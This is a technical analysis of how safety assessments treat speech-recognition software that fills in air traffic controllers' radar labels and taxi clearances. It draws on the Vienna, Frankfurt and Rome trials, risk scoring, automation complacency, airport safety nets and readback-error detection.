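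The authors did not study the effects of long-term use. They assessed noise, accents and radio interference only when these happened to occur in the trials, and they left cybersecurity to local assessments. They also say that connecting the software to other safety tools, such as conflict detection, may require a detailed analysis of how the systems interact. Yet the rating for hazard 8 already relies on such a connection, in which monitoring aids read the labels that the speech software fills in.

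The assessment was also meant to cover abnormal and degraded operations, but the SESAR Joint Undertaking notes that the Vienna trial addressed them only to a very limited extent.

In the Rome trial, two of the six controllers agreed that speech recognition did not increase the potential for human error, one disagreed and three were neutral. The project's summary suggests more agreement, stating that controllers confirmed there was no increase. The safety article does not include these answers because it uses only the Madrid and Vienna trials.

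The comparison with today's operations also depends on how carefully controllers check the software's entries. SESAR Joint Undertaking states that the software changes the controller's role in data entry from active to monitoring. Controllers have to think about an altitude to enter it by hand, but they may barely look at one they only have to check. The workshop's ratings rely on controllers continuing to check carefully, and without a long-term study there is no evidence that they will.

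### What each method can miss

The top-down approach can reveal differences that don't show up in the software. Extracting the wrong callsign is the same software failure whoever was speaking, but in the control room it is almost harmless after a controller's call and potentially serious after a pilot's. An SFMECA that started from the callsign module might put both cases in one row with one severity score. The walk-through of the controller's work separated them into hazards 4 and 5.

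SFMECA has the advantage of scoring detection separately. The SESAR severity rating already includes the expectation that someone will notice an error, so a reader sees only "class 5". In an SFMECA, the team would have to score detection for hazard 8, and anyone who doubted that controllers would notice the error could challenge that score.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* warns that analysis by function is not good at finding hazards in individual components. It can also miss hazards if the system description leaves out less obvious functions, so the guidance calls for combining it with other techniques. For example, a mistaken handover on the apron blocks later commands, but none of the eight SESAR hazards describes one error having this effect. Hazard 1 covers late output that distracts the controller, but not late output that might overwrite a manual entry, another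 failure from the apron. Analysts using a worksheet with a row for each timing failure would be more likely to consider overwriting.

The SESAR team's bottom-up analysis could have filled such gaps, but it covers only three components: the prediction of likely commands, the recogniser, and the module that turns words into commands. For the recogniser, it considers missing sound input and missing text output but not wrong words, which are a common failure of speech recognition. The fault trees include wrong output, but some of the listed causes only restate the hazard. For example, one cause of highlighting the wrong aircraft is that the software recognises the wrong callsign. The Frankfurt team's list of 26 root causes was probably more useful to developers.

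The three-row table points to one important common cause, the loss of flight plans, radar positions and other external data used to predict callsigns and commands. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that in at least one trial, predicting callsigns raised command recognition from 66.9% to 92.1% and callsign recognition from 71.6% to 97.8%. If the data feed failed, the software could suddenly miss about a third of commands, with every aircraft in the sector affected.

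The workshop rated each hazard on its own, and one missing command means only a few extra clicks for the controller. But losing a third of the commands at once in heavy traffic would force the controller back to manual entry without warning. Switching the software off would stop the unreliable output but leave the controller to do all the typing.

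## How is the controller's correction counted as a safety barrier?

Both assessments rely on people to stop errors that the software lets through, and the analysis can account for this in three places. In an SFMECA, a team gives a failure a low detection score if the controller will probably see it in time. In either method, the experts may choose a milder severity because the pilot follows the controller's voice on the radio. A team can also list the controller's means of correction as a mitigation. The SESAR requirements, for example, include manual correction, a reject button and an off switch.

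Each of the three is reasonable on its own, but problems arise when the same controller is used to lower more than one score, or when nobody has measured how often controllers correct the software.

### The pilot follows the voice

Suppose a controller clears a flight to descend to flight level 120 (about 12,000 feet), and the software enters 100. The pilot hears 120, reads it back and levels off there. The experts can rate the immediate effect as mild without assuming that anyone notices the wrong label, so this argument is stronger than one that relies on the controller's vigilance.

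The protection lasts only until somebody makes a decision based on the label. In this example, the controller may keep other aircraft away from levels that are free, which is somewhat inefficient. The opposite error is worse. If the controller clears the flight to level 100 and the label shows 120, the controller may later send a second aircraft to level 110, believing that the first will stay above it. The second pilot receives this clearance by voice and correctly follows it into the path of the first aircraft.

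The controller can catch the error early, during the readback, because they hear the pilot say "one zero zero" while the screen shows 120. But a controller who trusts the screen more than their own memory might wrongly correct the pilot instead of the label.

The pilot's obedience to a spoken instruction gives no protection if the instruction itself is wrong. The controller may have misspoken, or may have addressed the wrong flight because the software highlighted it. A severity score should therefore describe what can happen if a false entry stays on the screen until someone uses it, since the pilot's obedience protects for only part of that time.

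### Counting one controller twice

The next table scores one failure in four ways. In this failure, the software enters a stop point that the pilot never received, and the controller may send another aircraft across the junction. All scores are invented.

| Where the team counts the controller's correction | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 4 | 10 | 320 |
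| In detection | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 |
| In detection and severity | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| In detection and severity, and again as a mitigation | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |

The second row is correct. In the third, an expert has lowered the severity from 8 to 4 because the controller would fix the entry before anything happened, but the detection score already includes this correction. In the last row, the team also counts a reject button, which is only the tool the controller uses to make the same correction. The RPN falls by two thirds from the second row to the fourth, although the controller is no more likely to notice the false stop point.

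A team can avoid this by scoring severity as if nobody corrects the error, which follows the European space handbook's advice to leave safeguards out of severity. The team can still lower the severity score to account for the pilot obeying the controller, because that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error. A reject button can improve the detection score if it lets the controller act sooner, but the first detection score must then be for a system without the button.

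The Frankfurt team asked what could happen if nobody corrected an error, but it published no scores, so readers can't tell whether its severity scores reflect the answer. The SESAR assessment counts the controller's correction twice, once in the reasons for severity class 5 and again in the requirements for the software. This doesn't reduce any figure twice, because class 5 sets no frequency limit. But the requirements add little independent protection, since they mainly give the controller tools to make a correction that the severity class already assumes.

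### The Vienna trial

The trial of speech support for Vienna approach control measured how often controllers corrected the software. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2023) first reported the trial in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety*. Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023) give a fuller account in *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*.

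Twelve controllers from Austro Control, the Austrian air navigation provider, guided arrivals to one runway in DLR's simulator in Braunschweig between September and November 2022. They had 1 to 20 years of experience. Each worked four 35-minute runs, two with speech support and two with only a mouse, in medium traffic (30 arrivals an hour) and heavy traffic (42). The runs contained no departures, emergencies or runway closures. The controllers got better with practice, but about half started with speech support and the rest without, so the effect of practice should roughly cancel out in the totals.

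With speech support, the recognised values appeared in purple in the radar label, next to a green button to accept them and a yellow one to reject them. The controller could also change a value through a menu. If the controller did nothing for 10 seconds, the system accepted the values. The Düsseldorf trials had allowed 20 seconds.

The software recognised 92.5% of the commands that belonged in the label and got 2.4% wrong. The rest were missing. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report how many label entries were still wrong or missing after the controllers had had the chance to correct them:

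| | With speech support | Mouse only |
|---|---|---|
| Label commands given | 6,400 | 6,320 |
| Still wrong or missing | 219 | 617 |
| Share | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Per hour at one position | 16 | 44 |
| Total time spent on manual entry | 405 seconds | 12,700 seconds |

The hourly figures follow from the length of the runs, which add up to 14 hours in each condition.

The article gives 11.6% as the share for mouse-only entry, but 617 out of 6,320 is 9.8%. Dividing 617 by 5,320 gives 11.6%, so the cause is probably a single wrong digit. The correct total is more likely 6,320, because the controllers spoke almost the same number of words in both conditions (59,180 with speech support and 59,636 without), and 6,400 plus 6,320 is close to the 12,600 label commands reported for the whole trial. Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues put the share at "roughly 10%" in *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers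 with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*. Four of them also worked on the Vienna study.

By these counts, speech support cut the share of faulty entries by a factor of 2.9, though Ahrenhold and colleagues claim only a factor of two in their summary.

### About half of the errors remained

If the software failed to fill in 7.5% of 6,400 commands correctly, the controllers faced about 480 faulty entries. They corrected about 260 and left 219 (46%) uncorrected, so the controller worked as a barrier against a single error only slightly more than half the time.

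To stop an error, the controller has to notice it and then do something about it:

$$P(\text{residual error}) = P(\text{software error}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{act})\bigr)$$

Here P(act) is the probability that a controller who has noticed the error also corrects it. With the Vienna figures, this is 0.075 × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.034. The trial gives only the product of the probabilities of noticing and correcting, 0.54. The controllers may have noticed 60% of the errors and corrected nine out of ten of those, or noticed 90% and judged four out of ten of those not worth correcting. In the first case they would need help finding errors, and in the second they would need an easier way to correct them or a better reason to do so.

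The controller probably didn't notice most of the 219 uncorrected errors or thought they were unimportant. Lack of time is not a convincing explanation, because an entry took a little over two seconds on average in the mouse-only runs. At that pace, correcting all 219 would have taken about eight minutes out of 14 hours. Some of the errors may still have occurred when the controller had no time to correct them.

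A correction rate of 54% is far below what a stricter severity class would require. Under the assumptions used earlier for class 4 (ten commands per flight hour, 2.5% of them wrong), controllers and other safeguards would have to stop all but one in 250 wrong commands. If 46% got through, there would be about 0.12 uncorrected wrong commands per flight hour, more than 100 times the limit. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because controllers might correct wrong values more reliably than they fill in missing ones, and the published figures combine the two.

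### Fewer errors than with the mouse

The best argument for the software also comes from this trial: it would have led to fewer errors than manual entry even without the controllers' corrections. If they had corrected nothing, about 7.5% of the label commands would have been wrong or missing, compared with 9.8% when they entered everything by hand.

However, the number of errors is only a rough measure of safety. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe the errors in manual entry mainly as missing input, and an overloaded controller is more likely to skip an entry than to pick a false value. Speech software also produces false values that look as convincing as correct ones. At an error rate of 2.4%, it would have put about 150 false values into the labels.

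How much worse would a false value have to be to cancel the advantage? In the worst case, the controllers corrected none of the 150, and the other 69 or so residual errors were missing entries. If all 617 errors in manual entry were also missing entries, the two conditions would be equally harmful when

$$150\,w + 69 = 617, \qquad w \approx 3.7$$

where w is the harm of one false value, with a missing entry counting as 1. If the controllers corrected half of the false values, w would have to be about 6. For a radio frequency, a false value is hardly worse than a missing one. For an altitude, a factor of four or more is believable, so the trial alone can't settle whether speech support made the labels safer for the commands that matter most.

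A missing entry can do harm too, because the label then keeps showing the previous altitude clearance.

### Which comparison a safety case needs

European rules require a provider to show that a change does not make the service less safe than before. The trial's mouse-only runs do not represent Vienna's service before the change. Ahrenhold and colleagues note that the controllers had to enter every command in the trial, which they don't have to do in their usual system. The controllers were also using an unfamiliar prototype and handling more traffic alone than they were used to. These differences probably raised the number of missing entries in the mouse-only runs.

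The comparison is fair for a centre that will require full digital entry anyway and must choose between mouse and speech. Frankfurt is close to this case, because DLR expected entry of taxi clearances to become mandatory there from 2024. A centre that requires few entries today would be both adding data to the system and changing how controllers enter it. Its safety case should compare the new system with present practice, because colleagues and computer programs may begin to rely on the new entries.

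A relative comparison also doesn't show whether 3.4% is good enough for a particular use. One faulty entry every four minutes may be tolerable if the controller uses the label only as a reminder. But if someone else has to take over the traffic using the labels, the provider needs to know how many are false at a given moment. That depends on how many errors occur and how long each one lasts. People have far more opportunity to act on a false altitude that stays on the label for five minutes than on one that stays for ten seconds. The published Vienna results include the number of errors but not their duration.

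The most useful data for the safety case would be a list of residual errors by type of command, separated into false and missing, with the time each remained on the screen. Researchers could compile it from simulator recordings.

### What the Frankfurt controllers left out

The Frankfurt trial can't provide a similar correction rate because the team did not publish the number of residual errors. The team observed that controllers skipped some required entries when they had no speech support and left some of the software's errors uncorrected when they had it. One controller said, "If something takes too long, you leave it out." Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues explain that skipping an entry had no direct consequence for the controller as long as the person playing the pilot followed the spoken instruction.

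Skipped entries understate the mouse-only workload, which makes the sixfold fall in manual inputs look smaller than it was. Skipped corrections understate the workload with speech support, which makes the fall look larger. If Frankfurt's controllers had omitted as much as Vienna's, every 100 inputs recorded without speech support would represent about 111 needed inputs, and the 15 recorded with it would represent about 28, so the fall would be fourfold. This is only an illustration, because the two trials counted different things at different airports, but it shows how much of the measured reduction could come from inputs that controllers skipped.

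The people playing pilots had less freedom to skip inputs, since a missing one delayed the simulated aircraft or made it do the wrong thing. Their inputs fell by a factor of only 2.5. This figure probably understates the saving for controllers, because the people playing pilots also had to click on aircraft to get information for their own radio calls, and speech recognition of the controller could not replace those clicks.

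Controllers might correct entries more carefully in live operations than in the simulator, because the entries would matter. That would strengthen the barrier but reduce the workload saving. A provider shouldn't claim both the full safety benefit and the full workload benefit, because they depend on opposite assumptions about controllers' behaviour.

The time needed for checking supports the same conclusion. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the Vienna trial in *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates*. Time spent on manual entry alone fell from 12,700 to 405 seconds, a factor of 31, but once they included the mental effort of checking the software's output, the saving was "more than one third". A saving of exactly one third would leave about 8,000 seconds for checking, or 1.3 seconds per command. Controllers can save most of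 that time by checking less, but this weakens the barrier.

### Complacency

Automation complacency means that people check an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it has worked well so far. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey found that it arises mainly when people have several tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Approach controllers work in very similar conditions, since they are supposed to check purple numbers while talking to pilots and planning a landing sequence.

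In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman studied experienced controllers using a program that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The program improved the controllers' performance when it worked reliably, but when it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting that conflict than when they had no program. Checking a label is a different task from detecting a conflict, but the result illustrates how a program that improves performance on average can worsen it in the rare cases where the program fails.

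The Vienna trial wasn't designed to reveal such an effect over time. Each controller worked with speech support for only 70 minutes, plus part of a training run, and the software made errors often enough to keep them alert. At an error rate of 2.4%, a controller would see about 11 wrong values an hour. After a year with software that makes one such error per shift, a controller might check much less carefully.

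Controllers' own impressions are a poor guide to how well they check. In the medium-traffic runs in Vienna, they tended to rate their performance slightly higher without speech support, even though manual entry left far more faulty labels overall. Ahrenhold and colleagues suspect that some controllers misread the scale. But these scores, like the Frankfurt ratings, can't reflect errors that the controllers overlooked.

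Complacency can't raise the number of residual errors above the number the software makes. If recognition rose from 92.5% to 97%, at most 3% of entries would be faulty even if controllers stopped checking completely, which is less than the 3.4% left in Vienna. As with highlighting, though, each remaining error may be more dangerous because the controller has learned to trust the software.

### Human error probabilities

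Analysts often quantify human checking by looking up a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a given task. The best-known collection of these probabilities is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which Swain and Guttmann wrote for American nuclear power plants. For someone checking another person's routine work, it suggests a 0.1 probability of missing an error if the checker uses written material, and 0.2 if not.

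The Vienna controllers left 46% of the errors uncorrected. The comparison with plant staff is loose, because plant staff check as a separate task, while controllers check between radio calls and may deliberately ignore an error they have seen. Even so, an analyst who used the handbook's value of 0.1 would have credited the controllers with stopping 90% of the errors, when the only direct measurement showed 54%. Rates measured on the system being analysed are a better basis for the detection score than values from another industry.

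Swain and Guttmann also warn against treating two human actions as independent when the same person performs both or the same circumstances affect both. Their method raises the probability of the second failure, given the first. With N as the probability of failure when the actions are independent, it becomes

$$P = \frac{1+6N}{7}\ \text{(moderate dependence)}, \qquad P = \frac{1+N}{2}\ \text{(high dependence)}$$

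For N = 0.2, the probability that the checker misses the error is 0.31 under moderate dependence and 0.6 under high dependence. Under high dependence, this probability is never below one half, however reliable the checker is in general.

### When the software and the controller fail together

Multiplying the software error rate by the controller's miss rate assumes that the controller is equally likely to notice an error whether errors are frequent or rare. Heavy traffic makes this doubtful. In Vienna, the command recognition rate was 92.7% in medium traffic and 91.7% in heavy traffic, and controllers spoke about 19% more words in heavy traffic. Together, these differences mean about a third more faulty commands in the same time, while the controllers had less attention to spare for noticing them.

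The ten-second limit adds to the pressure on controllers. They gave a label command every eight seconds on average, so a new value often appeared before the previous one had been accepted. In the heaviest traffic, radio calls took up 70% of the time on the frequency. A controller already talking to the next pilot may not check the last label before the system accepts it.

Callsigns that sound alike are another link between the software's errors and the controller's failure to catch them. If two flights with similar callsigns are close together, the software may choose the wrong one, and the controller may overlook the mistake for the same reason.

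Speech recognition can help controllers notice when they have misspoken. Suppose a controller intends to clear a flight to level 120 but says 110. With manual entry, the controller would probably type 120, and the label would not show that the pilot heard a different level. Speech software enters 110, the level the pilot is going to fly to, so the controller can see the mistake on the label.

But the controller remembers intending 120 and may take the 110 for a recognition error. If they change the label to 120 without calling the pilot, the correction creates the hazard by replacing a correct record with a false one while the aircraft continues to 110. An analysis that counts every manual change as a repaired error would record this as a success. Training controllers to listen to the readback before they change the label could reduce the risk, since the pilot repeats what they heard.

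### Automatic acceptance or confirmation

In the Vienna trial, the system accepted a value if the controller didn't respond to it. The alternative is to discard any value that the controller doesn't confirm, as in the preliminary trials for Düsseldorf. To compare the two rules, suppose there are 1,000 commands at the Vienna rates, with 925 correct, 24 wrong and 51 missing, and that the controller overlooks every fifth command but handles all the others perfectly.

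| Rule for unconfirmed values | False values left | Missing entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Accept after ten seconds | 5 | 10 |
| Discard | 0 | 200 |

Discarding removes five false values but also loses 185 correct ones, so it makes sense only if a false value does about 38 times as much harm as a missing one. Automatic acceptance is therefore the better rule for most commands.

A controller who must click to confirm every value will soon click without reading, because about 39 of every 40 values displayed in Vienna were correct. The system will then log approvals for values the controller did not check.

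Selective confirmation, in which the controller confirms only certain commands, keeps the number of requests down. The Frankfurt team had originally planned to use it. Choosing the commands is difficult because the most dangerous errors aren't necessarily the most frequent. At the error rates of the Frankfurt trial, a controller confirming every displayed command would find about one in eight GIVE_WAY commands wrong but only about one in 110 HOLD_SHORT commands, even though a false stop point can be more serious. Frequent errors would keep the controller alert when confirming GIVE_WAY, but with HOLD_SHORT the controller would be tempted to click automatically unless the software used its confidence scores to ask only about doubtful commands.

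The system could also accept values automatically but mark them, for example with a paler colour, until someone confirms them. A colleague taking over the position could then see which entries a person had checked. The marking would require no clicks, but controllers might soon stop paying attention to it if the screen were full of pale values.

### Helping the controller notice

The software needs at least visible feedback and a quick way to undo an action where undoing has only one meaning, such as the handover button at Frankfurt. But feedback works only if the controller looks at the right place. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend that research concentrate on attention guidance, which points the controller to entries that may be wrong or missing. They consider this more promising than trying to raise recognition from 92.5% to 95% or 99.9%. The Vienna figures partly support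 this view. If guidance raised the share of corrected errors from 54% to 80%, residual errors would fall from 3.4% to 1.5%. The software would need to recognise about 97% of commands to achieve the same with an unchanged correction rate.

The hints must come from information that the recogniser did not use, or they will miss the same errors. A low confidence score flags uncertain results but misses errors that the recogniser scored with high confidence. Controllers would also learn to ignore the hints if too many were false.

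Data sent by the aircraft provide a more independent check. Many airliners transmit the altitude selected on the autopilot over a radar data link called Mode S. If the label shows 120 and the pilot has selected 100, a program can flag the difference before the aircraft leaves its level. The selection depends on what the pilot hears and enters, and is unaffected by the speech software or the controller's attention. A mismatch doesn't show where the error occurred, but a wrong label and a misheard instruction both need attention.

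The program can't flag a mismatch immediately, because pilots take some seconds to select a new altitude. The check also misses a controller's slip of the tongue if the software and the pilot both registered the wrong number as spoken, because the label and the autopilot then match. It works better for altitudes than for instructions that don't show clearly in the transmitted data. On the apron, pilots make no equivalent selection for a taxi route. A program can compare the route on the screen with the aircraft's position, but it will usually detect a false route only when the aircraft turns off it.

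## What changes when speech output feeds runway alerts or other automatic functions?

A false taxi route in the surface movement system does no harm until a person or program uses it. A controller who reads it may remember saying something else and correct it. A program cannot make that check and acts on the entry at once. It may raise an alert, withhold one or switch taxiway lights. The Frankfurt team's low scores depended on an apron with no runways or alerts, so they do not cover this use.

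### Airport safety nets

A safety net is a program that warns controllers of a danger that normal procedures have failed to prevent. The European ATM Master Plan, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, describes three for airports:

| Function | What it compares | When it warns |
|---|---|---|
| Runway monitoring and conflict alerting (RMCA) | Positions of aircraft and vehicles around the runway | Shortly before a possible collision |
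| Detection of conflicting clearances (CATC) | A new clearance with earlier ones, and usually with aircraft positions | When the controller enters the clearance |
| Conformance monitoring (CMAC) | An aircraft's movement with its clearances and route | When the aircraft deviates |

RMCA relies on surveillance, so speech errors hardly affect it, but according to *Results from SESAR Exercise at Hamburg Airport*, alerts of this type often come at the very last moment and require an immediate reaction. CATC can warn earlier because it checks each clearance as the controller enters it into the electronic flight strip. If a controller clears one aircraft to line up and another to take off on the same runway, the alert can appear before either aircraft moves.

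Because CATC and CMAC depend on recorded clearances, the European ATM Master Plan states that controllers shall enter all clearances given to aircraft or vehicles into a digital system. It does not specify how, and speech software is one option.

The legal basis is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/116* (2021). It replaced a 2014 regulation that required the airports concerned to operate safety nets from 1 January 2021. As adopted, the new regulation moved the deadline to 31 December 2025.

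Alerts are also spreading beyond the runway. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Alerts for reduction of collision risks on taxiways and runways* calls for extending CATC to the entire area where aircraft move and adding more conformance alerts. An earlier research project, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Airport Safety Nets for controllers*, included aprons, stands and gates. Aprons without alerts, like the one the Frankfurt team analysed, may therefore become less common.

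### When an alert stays silent

Suppose a tower controller uses speech software to enter runway clearances:

1. The controller clears DLH446 to line up from an intersection partway along the runway.
2. The software misses the command, and the system still shows the flight holding short.
3. The crew reads the clearance back correctly and taxis onto the runway.
4. The controller forgets about DLH446 and clears another aircraft to take off from the start of the runway.
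5. The software enters the take-off clearance correctly. CATC finds no line-up clearance that conflicts with it and stays silent.
6. RMCA gives a warning when the second aircraft is already accelerating towards the first.

On the apron, a wrong entry does limited harm because the pilot follows the controller's spoken instructions. Here the pilot also follows them, and so enters the runway with no record of the clearance.

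CATC or CMAC could interrupt this sequence. If CATC also checks positions, it may detect DLH446 on the runway at step 5. CMAC may give an alert at step 3, because an aircraft is entering the runway without a recorded clearance. The crew has done nothing wrong, but the alert reveals the missing record. It helps only if the controller then records the clearance rather than dismissing the alert as a nuisance.

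A missing command can also prevent a CMAC alert on a taxiway. If the software misses an order to hold short, CMAC has no stop point to check, so it can't warn the controller when the crew taxis past it. At Frankfurt, the software missed 9.9% of these orders even when the calls were split perfectly. CMAC would have been unable to check those stops until the controller entered the missing orders.

This doesn't necessarily make the airport less safe than one without CMAC. A monitor that has 90% of the stops in its data can catch 90% of overruns, while an airport without a monitor relies entirely on people. The danger is that controllers may stop looking because they trust the alerts. If they stopped completely, 10% of overruns would go undetected, which is worse than before only if controllers used to catch more than 90% unaided.

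Manual entry also leaves gaps, and in the Vienna trial it left more than speech support did. If the same were true of runway clearances, speech software would lead to fewer missed alerts than the mouse. But nobody in the trial entered runway clearances, so an airport would have to compare the two methods for each type of clearance.

### When an alert sounds for nothing

Suppose an apron controller sends a flight along taxiway N8, and the software enters N instead. The crew correctly turns onto N8, and CMAC wrongly reports that the aircraft has left its route. The controller looks at the aircraft, tries to remember the instruction and perhaps calls the crew to check. Meanwhile, another aircraft begins its pushback into the path of a third, and the controller notices too late.

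The controller may also believe what the screen shows and tell the crew to stop or turn back, passing the recognition error on to the cockpit.

In the Frankfurt figures, the software got 3.9% of TAXI VIA commands wrong and missed 9.1%. If nobody corrected the entries, every 100 of these commands would lead to roughly 4 to 13 false route alerts, depending on how often a missed command left a wrong route on the screen. Real wrong turns are probably much rarer, so most route alerts would be false.

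Some surface movement systems also control the red stop bars at taxiway junctions and runway entrances. If the software enters a crossing clearance that the controller never gave, the system may switch off the lights in front of an aircraft that has to wait. A crew that heard "hold short" should still stop, but a crew that misheard would no longer have the lights to warn it. Missing a clearance that the controller did give is safer, because the lights stay on and the crew asks why.

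A single confidence threshold therefore can't suit every function. A strict threshold helps keep false clearances from switching off stop bars, but it also rejects some correct clearances that CATC needs. The developers could set a separate threshold for each function, or have the controller confirm any command that would switch off a stop bar.

### Scoring a dropped command again

The table rescores the dropped command from the apron worksheet, using a missed hold-short instruction as the example. All scores are invented for illustration.

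| Setting | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apron without alerts | 2 | 8 | 5 | 80 |
| Apron where controllers rely on CMAC | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| Taxiway leading to a runway, with CMAC | 9 | 8 | 6 | 432 |

Severity changes most, rising to 4 on the apron and 9 near the runway. It rises on the apron only because controllers have come to rely on an alert that will not sound. Near the runway, a crew that passes the stop may meet an aircraft taking off or landing. Detection also worsens slightly near the runway because higher speeds leave less time to notice the error. Occurrence stays at 8 because the software drops as many commands as before.

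An occurrence score of 8 refers to dropped commands, not collisions. A collision also requires a crew to pass the stop and another aircraft to be in the way.

Alerts can also lower an RPN while making the controller's work harder. The wrong taxi route scored 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 without alerts. With CMAC, a team might raise severity to 4 for the distraction but improve detection to 3 because the alert exposes the wrong route. The RPN would fall to 4 × 6 × 3 = 72, although the controller must also handle false alerts. A team should therefore give false alerts their own row.

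### Checking the pilot's readback

Speech software can also create a new safety net by comparing the pilot's readback with the controller's instruction. Chen, Kopald and colleagues at the American research organisation MITRE worked on safety nets for towers in *Speech Inputs to Surface Safety Logic Systems* (2015) and on readbacks in *Read Back Error Detection Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017).

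The 2017 prototype recognised 79% of callsigns spoken by tower controllers and 63% of those spoken by pilots. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues point out in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (2021) that at such rates the software would flag one in ten readbacks, although only about 2% contained an error. At least 80% of the alerts would be false, even if the software caught every real error.

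Helmke and colleagues worked on the same problem in HAAWAII, a European project led by DLR. They recorded real radio traffic from Iceland's en-route airspace, the London approach area, and Vienna approach and its neighbouring sectors. The project aimed to detect more than 50% of readback errors with a false alarm rate below 10%.

The software converts the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback into commands and compares those, because comparing the words would fail when pilots shorten or rearrange them. For example, "one one nine decimal eight" may come back as "nineteen eight". The software also has to track the conversation. If a controller clears a flight to level 370 and the pilot reads back 380, a yellow warning appears at once. It disappears if the controller corrects the pilot and turns red if nobody reacts within a few seconds. If the controller answers "roger" to the wrong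 readback, the warning stays.

The number of alerts also depends on what counts as an error. Pilots left out units such as "flight level" in 26% to 42% of their calls, depending on the provider. The project and the international controllers' federation decided to count a missing unit as a readback error. Helmke and colleagues calculated that this would produce at least one alert per minute. These alerts would count as true, so the software could meet the 10% target and still annoy controllers with alerts about harmless omissions.

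### How many alerts would be true?

HAAWAII defines the false alarm rate as the share of alerts that are false. In many other fields, the term means the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. When errors are rare, the two definitions give very different rates.

At the 2% error rate that Helmke and colleagues use, 10,000 readbacks include 200 wrong ones and 9,800 correct ones. If the software detects half of the errors, it gives 100 true alerts. Under HAAWAII's definition, a false alarm rate of 10% adds only about 11 false alerts. Under the other definition, 10% of the correct readbacks would set off 980 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in ten would be true.

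The project calculates its rate from how well the software understands both speakers:

$$FA = \frac{(1-r)\,E}{r\,R + (1-r)\,E}$$

Here r is the share of readbacks that contain an error, R is the probability that the software recognises both the instruction and the readback correctly, and E is the probability that it gets at least one wrong. If recognition errors in the two calls are independent, R is the product of the two recognition rates, and E is the sum of the two error rates minus their product.

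Helmke and colleagues apply this to some of the best results from real recordings of controllers, with 92% of commands recognised and 0.6% wrong. For pilots, they assume 85% recognised and 2% wrong. This gives R = 78% and E = 2.6%, and 62% of the alerts are false. The next table also shows the result for software that barely meets the SESAR requirements for radar labels (85% and 2.5% for controllers, 75% and 5% for pilots).

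| Per 10,000 readbacks, 200 of them wrong | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAAWAII's target | 100 | 11 | 10% |
| Best controller results, assumed pilot results | 156 | 254 | 62% |
| Minimum SESAR requirements for labels | 128 | 723 | 85% |

The Vienna controllers gave about 457 label commands per hour. At that rate, software that just met the SESAR minimum would produce 39 alerts an hour, 33 of them false. Software that is accurate enough to fill in labels can therefore still produce too many false alerts to be useful for checking readbacks.

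The share of false alerts also depends on how often pilots make mistakes. Earlier studies report communication error rates from less than one in 100 calls to one in 16, partly because they define errors differently. With the best controller results above, 77% of alerts would be false at an error rate of one in 100, but only 33% at one in 16. An airport should measure its own error rate before it promises a particular alert quality.

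To keep false alerts within the 10% target, the software needs a very low error rate (E) but only a moderate recognition rate (R). With R = 50%, E can be at most about 0.11%, or one readback in 900. Helmke and colleagues give a limit of about 0.2% when recognition is better. In their conclusion they give 0.5%, but by their own calculations at least 20% of alerts would be false at that rate.

Even a true alert may concern an error the controller has already noticed. According to older studies cited by Helmke and colleagues, en-route controllers notice 90% of readback errors, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers 50%. If the software detects half of the 200 errors, and is equally likely to detect those the controller notices and those the controller misses, its 100 true alerts would include 10 errors that an en-route controller would have missed, compared with 37 for a tower controller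 and 50 for an approach controller. The case for such software is therefore much stronger in approach control than en route.

### Results on real recordings

In 2021, HAAWAII was far from its target. After training on six hours of local speech, the software got 5% of commands wrong at one air navigation provider and 12% at another. Even with perfect transcripts, it got 0.6% and 1.2% wrong at two of the three providers, above the 0.2% limit, so better speech recognition alone would not have been enough. However, the checked samples were small.

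Speech recognition improved considerably. In 2021, word error rates were 8% to 11% for controllers and 17% to 23% for pilots. Helmke and colleagues reported in 2024 that the project had reached 2.8% for London's controllers and 2.9% for Iceland's, and 7.1% and 10.4% for the pilots. These rates measure errors in words, so they can't show whether the alerts met the target.

The 2021 paper proposes several ways to reduce false alerts. The software could use more than one recogniser and give an alert only if all of them agree, or compare a suspected error with what the aircraft does next. It should stay silent when in doubt. Each measure also makes the software miss more real errors. This is acceptable as long as controllers still listen to every readback as carefully as before. If they begin to treat silence as confirmation and the software detects 50% of errors, neither they nor the software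 will catch the other half.

### When the software moves the aircraft

Speech software can also enter commands for simulation pilots, the people who play the pilots in a simulator. The designer then has to decide whether a person must approve a command before the simulated aircraft carries it out.

In DLR's en-route simulations in 2023 and 2024, a recognised command appeared in the flight's strip, and the simulation pilot could accept, change or reject it. Two people handled the traffic, whereas an earlier simulation with very heavy traffic had needed four. In April 2024, the software missed or misrecognised about one in six relevant commands. The simulation pilots corrected at least 206 of these 283 errors (73%) within the time allowed, normally 30 seconds, or 60 if the software had supplied nothing. The other 77 were 4.5% of all relevant commands. They included flight levels of 330 instead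 of 320 and 290 instead of 390, which in real traffic could put two aircraft at the same level.

In March 2024, a wrong recording setting raised the word error rate to 21.6%. Although the simulation pilots knew that they couldn't trust the output, about one command in ten still remained wrong or missing. Their short training may be part of the reason.

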